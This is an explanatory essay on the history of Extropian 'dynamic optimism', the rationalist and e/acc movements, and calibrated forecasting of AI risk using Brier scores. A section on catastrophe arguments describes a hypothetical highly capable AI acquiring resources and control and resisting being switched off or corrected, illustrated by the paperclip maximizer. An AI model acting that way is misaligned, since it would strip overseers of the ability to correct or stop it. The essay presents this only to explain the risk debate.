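# Optimism as a Chosen Attitude and Calibrated Belief about AI Risk

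## The movements behind the dispute

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is and about whether optimism is something a person can choose. Suppose two readers have seen the same test results and the same arguments about where the technology leads. One says we should choose to be optimistic, because people who expect to find a good way forward are the ones who look for it. The other says optimism is not something to choose, and that a person should expect a good outcome as strongly as the evidence supports, whether or not that is encouraging.

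Much of the history of both positions took place on one email list. In the 1990s the Extropians, an early group of technological futurists, made optimism a principle for members to adopt and practise. The rationalists, an internet community that formed in the following decade and included some of the same people, held that belief should follow the evidence. In 2022 a third movement, effective accelerationism, again treated optimism as a virtue, this time in open opposition to people who warn about AI.

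In January 2026, four of the original participants from the Extropians' list, Max More, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, debated the future of AI online. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI, arguing that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and the technology might help. Yudkowsky stood by the claim in the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vita-More said that the four had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned".

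### The Extropians and their list

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including disease, ageing and unavoidable death. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 but didn't build a philosophy on it. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More traces the modern sense to an essay he published in 1990. He presents transhumanism as a descendant of Enlightenment humanism that shares its trust in reason and progress. Humanists relied on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists would also change the body and brain.

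Extropianism was the first worked-out version of this view. More's friend Tom W. Bell coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order and vitality, and its capacity and drive to improve. He and Bell, who then wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They later founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Bostrom's history of transhumanism (2005). More dates the email list to 1991.

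Bostrom lists the early Extropian principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Dynamic optimism was Max More's name for an active, constructive attitude of looking for possibilities and acting on them. Spontaneous order, the idea that people dealing freely with one another produce a working society without a central plan, made the movement lean libertarian. More later moved away from this and replaced spontaneous order with "open society". The movement was also playful. A reporter for the Ottawa Citizen (1995) found Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and members who had renamed themselves, including More, who was born Max O'Connor.

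The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list probably mattered more. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropians in that decade, recalls in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that members discussed AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), uploading minds to computers, cryptography and space settlement. Bostrom concedes that the quality of such online discussion varied widely, but he thinks the best of it was far ahead of anything in print.

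Writing to the Extropians' list did not necessarily mean sharing the movement's views. Bostrom notes that the list and conferences also drew people who liked to talk about the future and "were not necessarily joiners". Later writers make large claims for the list's influence. Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson among its prominent members, along with all three of the people he considers likely to have invented bitcoin. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, cryptocurrency, effective altruism and modern AI philosophy back to it. The overlap of people is well documented, but it is harder to establish how much of any later idea came from the list.

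### Four people from one circle

Max More, a British-born philosopher who moved to California, is the main source for the idea that optimism is something to practise. He also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its present sense. He says in *Welcome to Max More* that he led the Alcor Life Extension Foundation from 2011 to 2020. Alcor preserves people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

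Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the list younger and more impatient for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked other members who had founded the Extropy Institute and a similar body, where their first money came from, and how they found volunteers. He added that readers could guess why he wanted to know. The next year he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He promoted superintelligence at first but later reversed his position. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the institute turned to the risks of AI in 2005. Yudkowsky has since become the best-known advocate of the view that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

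Robin Hanson is an economist whom Bostrom remembers as one of the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. In 2006 he and Yudkowsky started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in reasoning and how to avoid them.

The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the same circle. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded a separate institution, the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism the academic respectability that some critics thought its earlier gatherings had lacked. He later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied humanity's long-term prospects until it closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024) wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he calls an epitaph.

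Optimists and worriers overlapped in this circle. Max More recalls that early transhumanists mostly argued for the good that technology could do, because almost nobody else took the possibilities seriously. As the ideas became more plausible to outsiders, transhumanists paid more attention to what could go wrong, and some came to focus on the chance that AI or another technology would end the human race.

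### The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe

Fiction writers raised the worry first. Muehlhauser's (2012) survey of early statements about AI risk lists Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots grow in power and kill all but one human. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) is closer to the modern argument. Its machines have a rule to serve people and guard them from harm, and they follow it so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. The harm comes from a rule that poorly described what its makers wanted, not from malice or malfunction.

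The argument in its present form has several steps, the first of which concerns capability. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Transhumanists have never agreed on whether anything so sudden will happen, but the argument requires only that AI systems at some point become much more capable than the people trying to direct them.

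Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but developers produce large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training them on enormous amounts of text, and nobody writes out the resulting rules. Yudkowsky complains that such models are "black boxes" whose makers cannot inspect the inner workings well enough to know why a model does what it does. If that holds for much stronger systems, their makers could not be sure what aims training had produced.

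The last step combines the first two. A very capable system whose aims differ even somewhat from human aims would have reasons to acquire materials, energy and control, because these help with almost any goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which, without hating anyone, takes apart everything within reach for raw material, including people. If such a system is more capable than its makers, they may be unable to switch it off or correct it once they notice the mistake.

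Critics reject different steps of the argument. At the January 2026 debate, some participants replied to Yudkowsky that language models are tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be far easier to inspect. Others argued for several layers of imperfect safeguards, each catching some of what the others miss, whereas Yudkowsky thinks anything short of getting it right will fail. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, doubts that AI will suddenly become much more powerful. In a December 2023 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he argued that controlling matter requires information about the world, and that gathering it takes substantial resources however intelligent the machine is.

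Many people express their overall view as their p(doom), the informal term for the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Fridman said in the same interview that he had just polled his followers on it, and that they split between those who thought doom very likely and those who thought it very unlikely.

The question is more pressing now than when the list began. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI has solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, which is the kind of work Good had in mind. Researchers still lack dependable ways to align these systems or monitor what they do.

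### The rationalist community

The rationalist community grew up around the blog *Overcoming Bias* and its successor, the forum LessWrong. Its members try to form true beliefs and act effectively on them, drawing on probability theory and psychological research on systematic errors in judgement. They commonly state their beliefs as probabilities, called credences, and they prize calibration, which means that things they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A rationalist who felt more hopeful than the evidence allowed would ordinarily consider that an error.

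This is less of a break with the Extropians than it may sound. More had made "rational thinking" one of his principles by 2003, and he counts the two websites as the clearest sign of transhumanists' interest in avoiding bias. Both communities respect evidence, but they treat optimism differently.

Rationalists were among the earliest champions of AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent the catastrophe just described. So were effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The New Atlantis suggests that for years wealthy technologists supported such work much as a financier might support the arts. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful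 than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three of the main developers, signed a Center for AI Safety statement warning of a risk of extinction.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that calls for faster technological development, especially of AI. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. The name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, and followers call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Several prominent investors took up the movement, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up programme Y Combinator. The founders told followers more than once that they supported alignment work and objected to fear as the main guide to innovation.

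Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Verdon, Fortune (2023) reported. He had earlier led work on physics and AI at Alphabet's research arm X, according to The Atlas Society's *Gill Verdon*, and in 2022 had founded the AI hardware company Extropic. In the Fridman interview he said that he and his fellow founders had wanted "a sort of viral optimistic movement". The movement has no formal organisation, and Verdon invites people to adapt its ideas as programmers adapt shared code.

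Old Extropians saw a resemblance between e/acc and their own movement. Prisco wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to his first encounter with extropy in the 1990s. In November 2024, More announced an essay on e/acc in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, calling the movement "more right than wrong" but saying that it has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism". E/acc's founders had written in their notes on its principles that, unlike transhumanism, it has no particular allegiance to biological life. More considers this contrast mistaken, and many transhumanists had long accepted that a mind might run on something other than a brain.

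The company's name looks borrowed from "extropy", but Verdon has not confirmed this. When he told Fridman how the company began, he described his frustration with noise in quantum computers and a plan to build AI hardware on the physics of heat and disorder, but he did not explain the name. The adjective "extropic" already existed. Bostrom wrote of "extropic art" in 2005, and More uses the word in the title of his newsletter. But a company that works with thermodynamics could also have chosen the name as a play on "entropy", so the name alone does not show that Verdon took his optimism from the Extropians.

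## What Max More meant by dynamic optimism

Max More set out dynamic optimism in an essay of about 1990, rewrote it completely in 1996 and put the new version online in 1997. He also made it a clause of the Extropian Principles, a short statement of the attitudes that members shared. Pavel Šuchmann translated the first essay into Czech as *Dynamický optimismus* (More, 1998). More wrote in *New Dynamic Optimism essay* (More, 1997) that the original ran in issue 6 of *Extropy*, but he gave issue 8 in an earlier message to the list, *Re: Extropian Optimism*, and in his notes to the Principles.

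More meant the rewrite for a book and thought it less "drily philosophical" than the original. Members also shared the essay with people in trouble. In September 1997, a subscriber wrote that she was slowly dying and would be lucky to live another five years. Fabulich (1997) replied in *Re: Help! Leisure or Extro-Holocaust?* by reposting the whole essay, which he said was what made extropy great for him.

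The essay opens at a meeting in More's Oxford college in the mid-1980s, where a student was proposing another protest, this one against companies that invested in South Africa. More concluded that the people in the room hardly cared about the cause and had made opposing things a way of life. He rarely heard anyone discuss solutions. But he also distrusted cheerful people who told him that everything would work out. He wanted an attitude that would motivate people as optimism does but still leave them responsible for doing something.

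Max More defined dynamic optimism as "an active, empowering, constructive attitude" that creates the conditions for success by focusing on possibilities and opportunities and acting on them. He listed twelve characteristics of people who have it, five about how they interpret experience and seven about how they influence outcomes.

| Characteristic | What it asks of a person |
|---|---|
| **Interpreting experience** | |
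| Selective focus | Give most attention to the enjoyable and constructive parts of life |
| Refraining from complaint | Mention a difficulty only to help someone or to find a solution |
| Questioning limits | Doubt any supposed limit that nobody has convincingly demonstrated |
| Sense of abundance | See the world as full of options, and be for things rather than against them |
| Humour | Laugh at one's own faults and at dogma |
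| **Influencing outcomes** | |
| Rationality | Fit beliefs to the evidence and keep wishes out of them |
| Self-improvement | Treat the self as a process and keep working on it |
| Experiment | Try new methods and take calculated risks |
| Self-confidence | Believe that one can bring about good things |
| Self-worth | Believe that one deserves success and happiness |
| Personal responsibility | Act rather than wait for others, and live by one's values |
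| Choice of environment | Seek out people who support one's efforts or criticise them usefully |

More warned that the two groups overlap, since a hopeful reading of events tends to lead to action, which tends to lead to more hopeful readings. The first essay listed only eight characteristics. It included rationality in the definition but not in the list, and gave the advice about choosing company in a separate passage on keeping optimism healthy. By 1997 both were on the list, along with selective focus, and they do not fit together easily.

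### Optimism as a commitment

Early in both essays, More discussed people who say "I'm neither an optimist nor a pessimist. I'm a realist." This implies that optimists guess too high, pessimists guess too low and realists guess correctly. In the first essay, More objected that optimists and pessimists both consider themselves realists, so the words must describe something besides accuracy. He borrowed the term "psycho-epistemological" from the novelist Ayn Rand for traits that depend partly on temperament and partly on how a person finds things out.

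More puts this more plainly in the 1997 essay, where he calls the expectation that life will get better "a purely factual belief", which is either right or wrong. He says optimism is more than that because it involves "personal commitments to certain modes of thinking and behaving", not detached estimates of how likely good and bad events are.

Suppose two people each give a new business a 30% chance of lasting five years. One works out what would have to go right and starts on the first item, while the other waits to see what happens. Only the first is a dynamic optimist in More's sense. For More, optimism is a disposition, a habit of attention and action that is meant to leave one's probability estimates unchanged. It differs from optimism as an estimate, which is the belief, based on evidence, that a good outcome is likely.

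More held to this distinction when people challenged him. In February 1998, a subscriber suggested that "dynamic realism" would serve his followers better. In *Re: Julian Simon*, More (1998) replied that his principle did not require anyone to deny reality, because optimism was an attitude and a commitment rather than a neutral assessment of probability. He also said that committing to an improvement changes the odds of achieving it. A careful forecaster can accept this causal claim, because a good forecast accounts for how hard people will try.

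In the same part of the 1997 essay, More also claimed that the world is such that a realist must normally be an optimist. This claim is an estimate, so it could be false even if everything he said about commitment were true. A person could also adopt the commitment while believing that a particular danger would probably end in disaster.

His support for the second claim is uneven. In the essay he argued that we can find few provably impossible goals, apart from those that violate the laws of physics, and that for almost any improbable goal, somebody has already reached it. This shows that such goals are possible, not that they are likely. A list of successes cannot give the odds, because the people who made millions are easier to find than those who tried and failed. More made a better argument in the Principles, where he projected further progress from rising living standards, accelerating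 scientific learning and the number of researchers at work on ageing, medicine and computing. That argument is only as reliable as the trends behind it, and it gives little guidance about a technology with no track record. In his later survey of transhumanist philosophy, More wrote that transhumanists need not think progress inevitable or expect a future free of dangers.

### Passive optimism and faith

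Passive optimism is the expectation that things will turn out well without one's own effort. More disliked it at least as much as pessimism, and in the first essay he called it faith, meaning a conviction held without evidence, or despite contrary evidence the believer cannot refute. He did not object to people saying "I have faith in her" when they mean that she has been reliable before. In *dynamic faith in pancritical* (2011), a reply to More's essay on rationality, an admirer objected to the harsher usage and insisted that his own use of "faith" meant only trust, not blind trust. More's acceptance of earned trust answers part of that objection.

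More described faith as starting with confidence in an outside force. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) gives God, the state and extraterrestrials as examples. Someone who expects rescue from outside has less reason to work for it, and someone certain of rescue has none. Certainty also ends the search for contrary evidence, because a person who believes they have the final answer sees no reason to look further. More thought certainty appealed to people because it relieved them from having to act or think. He suspected that this appeal had roots in evolution, since early humans who were unsure whether to run or how to throw a spear were likely to die.

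A dynamic optimist treats an uncertain idea as a working hypothesis and acts on it without fully believing it. In the first essay, More gave the example of Newton's concept of mass, which physicists used to make an enormous number of correct predictions before relativity replaced it. A theory can therefore be very useful and still be wrong.

More judged whether a belief was faith by how the person responded to contrary evidence, not by how strongly they believed it. He was extremely sure that he lived in southern California and that the Earth orbits the Sun, but he didn't consider either belief faith. A weak belief could be faith if its holder refused to examine it.

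More applied the test to his own side. He had met people who hoped to upload their minds to computers but would not sign up for cryonics, the low-temperature preservation that Alcor offers, although they agreed it had a reasonable chance of working. They expected uploading to arrive before they needed it. Some were no longer young, and More thought their timetable unrealistic. Nobody had shown what equipment could preserve a whole personality, and an accident or illness could kill them first. He also noticed that many cryonics and uploading enthusiasts neglected their health. He wrote that believing in a guaranteed exit is much easier than exercising and watching what you eat.

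Some of them spoke as if uploading, or revival after being frozen, would end all of life's difficulties at once. More compared this to the Rapture, in which the faithful leave the world's troubles behind for paradise. He expected a longer life to bring different problems, so he sided with Thomas Donaldson, who preferred changing the body and mind gradually to uploading in a single step. Gradual change would require careful choices throughout, while uploading was supposed to transform people without any effort on their part.

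Suppose a person gives uploading a 20% chance of arriving in time and cryonics a 10% chance of working if they need it. Cryonics then helps in a tenth of the 80% of cases in which uploading comes too late, so signing up adds 8 percentage points to their chance of survival. Someone who is certain that uploading will arrive in time would expect neither signing up nor quitting smoking to improve their chance. The passivity More complained of follows logically from this false belief.

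Max More ranked transhumanist projects by how easily they could become matters of faith. Cryonics had some protection because the organisations offering it were struggling to survive and had to keep improving their methods and persuading sceptical outsiders. Universal Immortalism, the hope of eventually bringing back the dead through technology, had almost no protection. It was so remote that people could only ignore it or believe in it, and believers might be tempted to stop taking precautions, assuming that later immortals would recreate them.

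### How much effort an unlikely goal deserves

More saw that a principle of questioning limits could lead to absurdity, so in the first essay he sorted goals by what prevents people from achieving them. Some goals, such as control over ageing, are technically impossible, meaning that they are beyond present technology. Others are empirically impossible because they conflict with known laws of nature, as a perpetual motion machine does. Still others may be impossible to conceive.

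More thought that technical impossibility should not discourage anyone. He considered it a reasonable working principle that whatever the laws of nature permit will one day be technically possible, provided that technological progress continues. But he warned against assuming that something will be possible soon when nobody has any idea how to do it. Faster-than-light travel was a harder case because physical theory rules it out. Physicists might have to revise that theory, since no scientific theory is certain, but he thought the chance was too small to justify practical plans. It justified only speculation, which might lead to research.

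For the time and energy to give a goal, he proposed a rule. Effort should be proportional to feasibility multiplied by desirability. If we read feasibility as a probability *p* and put desirability on a scale *v*, then

effort ∝ *p* × *v*.

Suppose someone has 30 spare hours a week for two projects and divides them in proportion to each project's chance of success multiplied by its value. The first project has a 50% chance and is worth 10, so its product is 5. The second has a 5% chance and is worth 200, so its product is 10. The second therefore gets 20 hours and the first gets 10, and the person can choose this split while accepting that the second project will probably fail.

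The rule works badly if optimists overstate their chances. If enthusiasm raises their estimate of the second project's chance of success from 5% to 20%, its product rises to 40 and its share to nearly 27 hours, leaving a little over three for the safer project. More's rule therefore relies on honest probability estimates and gives an optimist no reason to inflate them.

Curt Adams, a critic of More's terminology, came to much the same view seven years later. Another subscriber had found a new heat-resistant microorganism and argued that being "realistic" meant giving up, since a realist would never have kept looking. Adams (1997), in *Re: Dynamic Optimism*, answered that this confused realism with pessimism. He argued that a proper comparison of costs and benefits will often favour a long shot if the prize is large enough. He added that the odds of finding a new microorganism were pretty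 high, as biologists knew only a small portion of species.

More's rule is rough. It leaves out how much an extra hour of work would improve the chances, which is what matters to someone deciding how to spend a week. A goal that will come about whatever we do scores highly even though it needs no work. The rule also works badly for very large values. A one-in-a-million chance of something worth ten million scores 10, the same as the long shot above, yet More thought such tiny chances did not justify practical plans. He seems to have had a minimum probability in mind but did not say what it was. He offered the rule as a suggestion and thought the rational limits of optimism would need their own article or book.

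### The argument over the name

Some members of the list thought that dynamic optimism encouraged wishful thinking, whatever More intended. In July 1997 Adams complained that there was more rubbish on the list and partly blamed the commitment to optimism. Forrest Bishop, a benefactor of the institute, agreed that wishful thinking needed to be kept clearly separate from critical thinking. More (1997), in *Re: Psychadelic and other Garbage on Extropians*, asked whether Bishop had read the essay, since the critical attitude was its whole point.

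Bishop (1997), who had read it a couple of years earlier, suggested "realistic optimism" in a reply under the same subject line. He said that outsiders took the existing name to mean wishful thinking, and recalled that the journalist Gary Stix, in a hostile *Scientific American* article on nanotechnology, had referred to a "dynamic optimism school" of technological forecasting. Stix had apparently taken the phrase for a way of making predictions, which was the reading More had tried to rule out. But Bishop mainly objected to other people, More included, telling him how and what to think.

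More (1997), in *Dynamic Optimism*, thought "realistic optimism" would get only a "huh?" from most people. He said almost everyone he had explained "dynamic optimism" to had liked it, and he would consider renaming it only if several people reported bad reactions. The next day the writer Damien Broderick (1997), in a message also headed *Dynamic Optimism*, said the name made him snigger because it reminded him of the Charles Atlas bodybuilding advertisements in the back of pulp magazines. He recommended "critical optimism", in lower case, which would connect the idea with mainstream philosophy and with Karl Popper's account of science as the testing of conjectures. More (1997), in *Re: Dynamic Optimism*, rather liked that name but planned to deal with critical thinking under another principle.

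The question came up again in September 1998, when More posted a draft of version 3.0 of the Principles. More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, said he wanted a slightly more sober style without losing all of the original spirit. Fabulich (1998), commenting on the draft, said he constantly had to explain "dynamic optimism" and preferred "critical optimism". In a second message, he argued that "critical" and "optimism" balanced each other, whereas a person who claimed to be "dynamically optimistic" would sound like a Pollyanna (Fabulich, 1998). Broderick (1998), in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, now doubted his own suggestion because, in his "bruised experience", people heard "critical" as carping and whining.

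More at first kept "dynamic" because it contrasted with "passive". In his reply to Fabulich, More (1998) offered, as a compromise, a sentence stating that dynamic optimism meant critical optimism. Two days later, in *Extropian Principles 3.0: Optimism*, More (1998) proposed "practical optimism", which he thought implied both action and criticism and had no New Age flavour. Broderick (1998), in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0: Optimism*, found it a little musty, like the title of an old hobbyist magazine, but the name stayed. Another subscriber, Sullivan (1998), complained more broadly in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0* that he had once tried explaining extropianism by reciting the Principles and thought he had sounded like a cult member.

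The wording of the clause changed less than its name. In the older version 2.6, reaching our goals "requires only" that we believe in ourselves, work diligently and revise our strategies. In version 3.0, More removed the word "only" and added a sentence equating practical optimism with critical optimism, as well as a separate principle of rational thinking. But in both versions he described the principle as fuelling action with "positive expectations", and wrote that Extropians foresee powerful remedies for ancient human ailments. Expectations are estimates, so the official summary blurred the distinction that the essay drew firmly. He later moved closer to the essay. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2004), which reprints the 2003 version, replaces the foreseen remedies with "a commitment to discovering" remedies. He also offered "proaction", which makes no reference to optimism, as another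 word for the attitude.

### Selective focus and the evidence a person sees

A better name could not settle whether the practice distorts belief. More's sixth characteristic, rationality, requires people to apportion their beliefs to the evidence, to avoid committing to unsupported claims they would like to be true, and to stay willing to revise their beliefs. A rationalist could agree with all of that, but two of the other characteristics affect which evidence a person sees.

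Selective focus is More's practice of giving most attention to the encouraging and useful parts of a situation. He argued that even the most rational person can't attend to everything, so we might as well choose the thoughts that lead to joy and constructive action. He added that this did not mean ignoring warnings. For example, someone with back pain should get it treated but can still enjoy a film in the meantime.

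More was right that we have to select which facts to focus on. But he selects the most encouraging facts, and these may not be the most informative. Suppose a project manager receives ten reports in a month, five good and five bad. She reads all the good ones closely but dwells on only two of the bad. If she later estimates from memory how the project is going, five of the seven reports she remembers are good, or about 71%, when the true share is half. Although she has not lied to herself and has fitted her belief to the evidence in front of her, her estimate will be too high unless she remembers that she filtered the reports and corrects for it.

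More's own examples go beyond directing attention. In the 1997 essay, he wrote that an optimist whose exercise routine is going well can take it as a sign that she will overcome her money troubles. When something goes badly, she treats it as a lesson for next time. Later in the essay, he criticised a woman who did badly in one job interview and concluded that nobody would ever employ her. He was right that one failure is weak evidence about a whole career, but he let the optimist generalise from a success at the gym to her finances, which is also weak evidence. If successes raise her confidence in her abilities and failures never lower it, her confidence can only go up. This changes what she believes, which More's sixth characteristic forbids.

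In the first essay, More drew a distinction that would have helped, between two ways of reframing an event, or changing what it means to us. One is to reinterpret the event itself, like the general under heavy fire who told his troops that they were not retreating but advancing in a different direction. More conceded that this can be self-deceiving rationalisation, though it can be useful when nobody knows the correct interpretation. The other is to accept the event as it is and ask what one can learn from it. This second kind doesn't change a person's view of the facts, so selective focus limited to it would do much less harm to their estimates.

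Max More also advised people to spend time with those who inspire and support them, and to make an effort to leave settings where others keep explaining why their plans will fail. This adds another filter, which may exclude people who have noticed a real flaw in a plan.

### Whether the safeguards are enough

More knew about these dangers, and he admitted in both essays that no sharp line separates dynamic optimism from the passive kind. People had to keep themselves from slipping into passive optimism, and he proposed some habits for doing so.

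More wanted people to stay open to obstacles. A dogmatic optimist refuses to look at signs of trouble, while a dynamic one recognises them and declines only to brood over what is unpleasant and unchangeable. This is sensible advice about mood but an incomplete guide to forecasting, because an unchangeable fact can matter as much to the outcome as any other. More also wrote that optimists attend to the downsides of life only as far as this enables them to move ahead. That rule may exclude evidence that a plan should be dropped, and people have to examine bad news properly before they know whether it is useful.

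He also recommended regular sessions of reflection in which people set goals and check their recent thinking. They would ask themselves whether they have stopped looking for ways to improve, whether they always consult the same sources, and whether they have made real progress or are just telling themselves that they will start "real soon now". These are good questions, but people have to answer them using the same judgement they are trying to check.

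His strongest safeguard is criticism from others. More wrote that people who hear only agreement end up with a distorted view of the world, and he wanted a balance of support and constructive disagreement. But he thought the critics should share one's commitment to rational, active optimism, because testing ideas on people fundamentally opposed to one's goals was neither encouraging nor enlightening. Friendly critics can catch a bad method or a fanciful idea, but they are less likely to catch a mistake the whole group shares, such as a belief that uploading is close.

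An exchange from July 1997 shows the gap. Adams said the phrase "dynamic optimism" reminded him of his last chief executive, who always believed that the company would start making a lot of money "next year", though it still hadn't. More (1997) replied in *Dynamic Optimism* that he could not tell whether the man was a dynamic optimist with a decent chance of a breakthrough or was deluding himself. He pointed out that after Edison's first hundred attempts at a light bulb, a friend might have told him to be realistic and give up.

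The comparison with Edison supports the executive's persistence but does not excuse his forecasts. Edison could have kept trying bulbs while expecting each one to fail. The executive's predictions had dates attached, and every one was wrong. More's checks might not have exposed him, because they are much better at detecting laziness than overconfidence. They test whether a person is still searching, experimenting and taking responsibility, and an energetic executive could do all of that while being wrong about next year's profits every year.

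What More saw on the list two years later only partly fits this. In December 1999 he warned members that some of them might be convinced of their own immortality, and said he had faced the fact that he might really die. One subscriber thought the members already agreed with him. In *Enthusiasm and reason*, More (1999) replied that nobody claimed immortality was guaranteed, but that enthusiasm can turn into unrealistic expectations, and these into dogma. He wrote that a clear distinction was useful, but "in practice it's a spectrum". He conceded that critics who said Extropians ignored the downsides of technology were partly right, at least about the early days. He said he was working to correct this and was glad that other organisations had also turned to risks.

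When another member said that the warning had shaken him, More (1999) replied "Good!" in *Re: optimism in the mass media*. He still saw enthusiasts for very long life who smoked heavily, ate badly and did not exercise, and cryonicists who seemed sure that the procedure would work and did not push for research into better methods. He had made almost the same complaint in the first essay, about nine years earlier. It would be unfair to blame all of this on optimism, since More attributed much of it to weakness of will, and plenty of people who have never heard of extropy smoke. Still, the group had had his safeguards for a decade, and people in it kept behaving in the ways he had designed them to prevent.

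The same messages also count in More's favour. He publicly told his followers that they might die, and Adams, Bishop and Broderick used the list to say what they disliked about one of the movement's central principles, so dynamic optimism did not stop its adherents from criticising one another. But these safeguards do not test a person's probabilities, so they are not enough to keep them accurate. More did not ask readers in either essay to write down how likely they thought a result was, and by when, and then compare the record with what happened. That habit would fit his sixth characteristic, and it would have made things difficult for Adams's executive.

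## What it takes for beliefs about AI risk to follow the evidence

Max More told his readers to fit their beliefs to the evidence but gave them no way to check whether they had. Forecasters check by writing down a probability for each question and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known. This works well for elections and the weather, but it is much harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, which has no precedent and might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts.

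### How to score a forecast

One common way to measure a person's credence in a claim is to ask how much they would pay for a coupon that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a coupon on rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.3, or 30%, provided they neither enjoy nor dread gambling.

When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, but calibration alone does not make her forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. She says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. She is just as well calibrated as the first, and her forecasts are far more informative.

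The Brier score rewards both qualities. For each forecast, it takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. The first weather forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

The same arithmetic shows what it costs to shade a forecast towards what one hopes. Suppose the true chance of a bad outcome is 30%. A forecaster who reports 30% has an expected score of

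0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

A more hopeful forecaster who reports 10% can expect

0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, then

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the true chance. It depends on the size of the error and not its direction, so a gloomy forecaster who reports 50% also scores 0.25. Exaggerating a danger to be on the safe side therefore reduces accuracy as much as understating it by the same amount. People can still prepare for a 30% danger as carefully as they like without changing their estimate of it.

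These are averages, and the worse forecaster can easily score better on a single event. The bad outcome does not happen seven times in ten, and in those cases the hopeful forecaster scores 0.01 and the honest one 0.09. Only a long record shows which forecaster is better, and forecasting tournaments provide such records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. By tracking accuracy, its organisers could identify people and methods that did substantially better than the baselines. People with outstanding forecasting records are known as superforecasters.

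### Yudkowsky's case against convenient beliefs

Yudkowsky's essays on rationality are about how to avoid wishful thinking, which scores reveal only after the fact. In *The Bottom Line* (2007), he imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer hired to promote one box writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that it contains the diamond, then fills the space above with all the supporting signs he can find. His conclusion was already right or wrong when he wrote it down, and what he adds above it doesn't change which box holds the diamond.

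An argument should raise the odds of a claim only if people are more likely to encounter that argument when the claim is true than when it is false. The clever arguer would have written a persuasive page whatever was in the box, so the page's existence is no evidence about the contents. The same applies to a company that would call its AI safe, or a campaigner who would predict disaster, regardless of the test results.

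The individual facts on the page may still matter. The next essay in the series deals with them and, according to the summary in LessWrong's *Rationality Reading Group*, advises that listeners must also consider what the speaker could have told them but didn't. The project manager in the earlier example needed this correction after dwelling on her good reports and forgetting most of the bad ones.

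*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply on the same forum, objects that nobody thinks the way Yudkowsky recommends. Its author always reaches a conclusion by intuition first, then looks for reasoning that supports it, and then checks the reasoning and discards whatever is defective. Most people probably argue this way, but doing so conflicts with Yudkowsky's norm only if they keep the conclusion no matter what the check finds. An intuition can respond to evidence, and a person who drops it when the supporting argument fails has not fixed the bottom line in advance.

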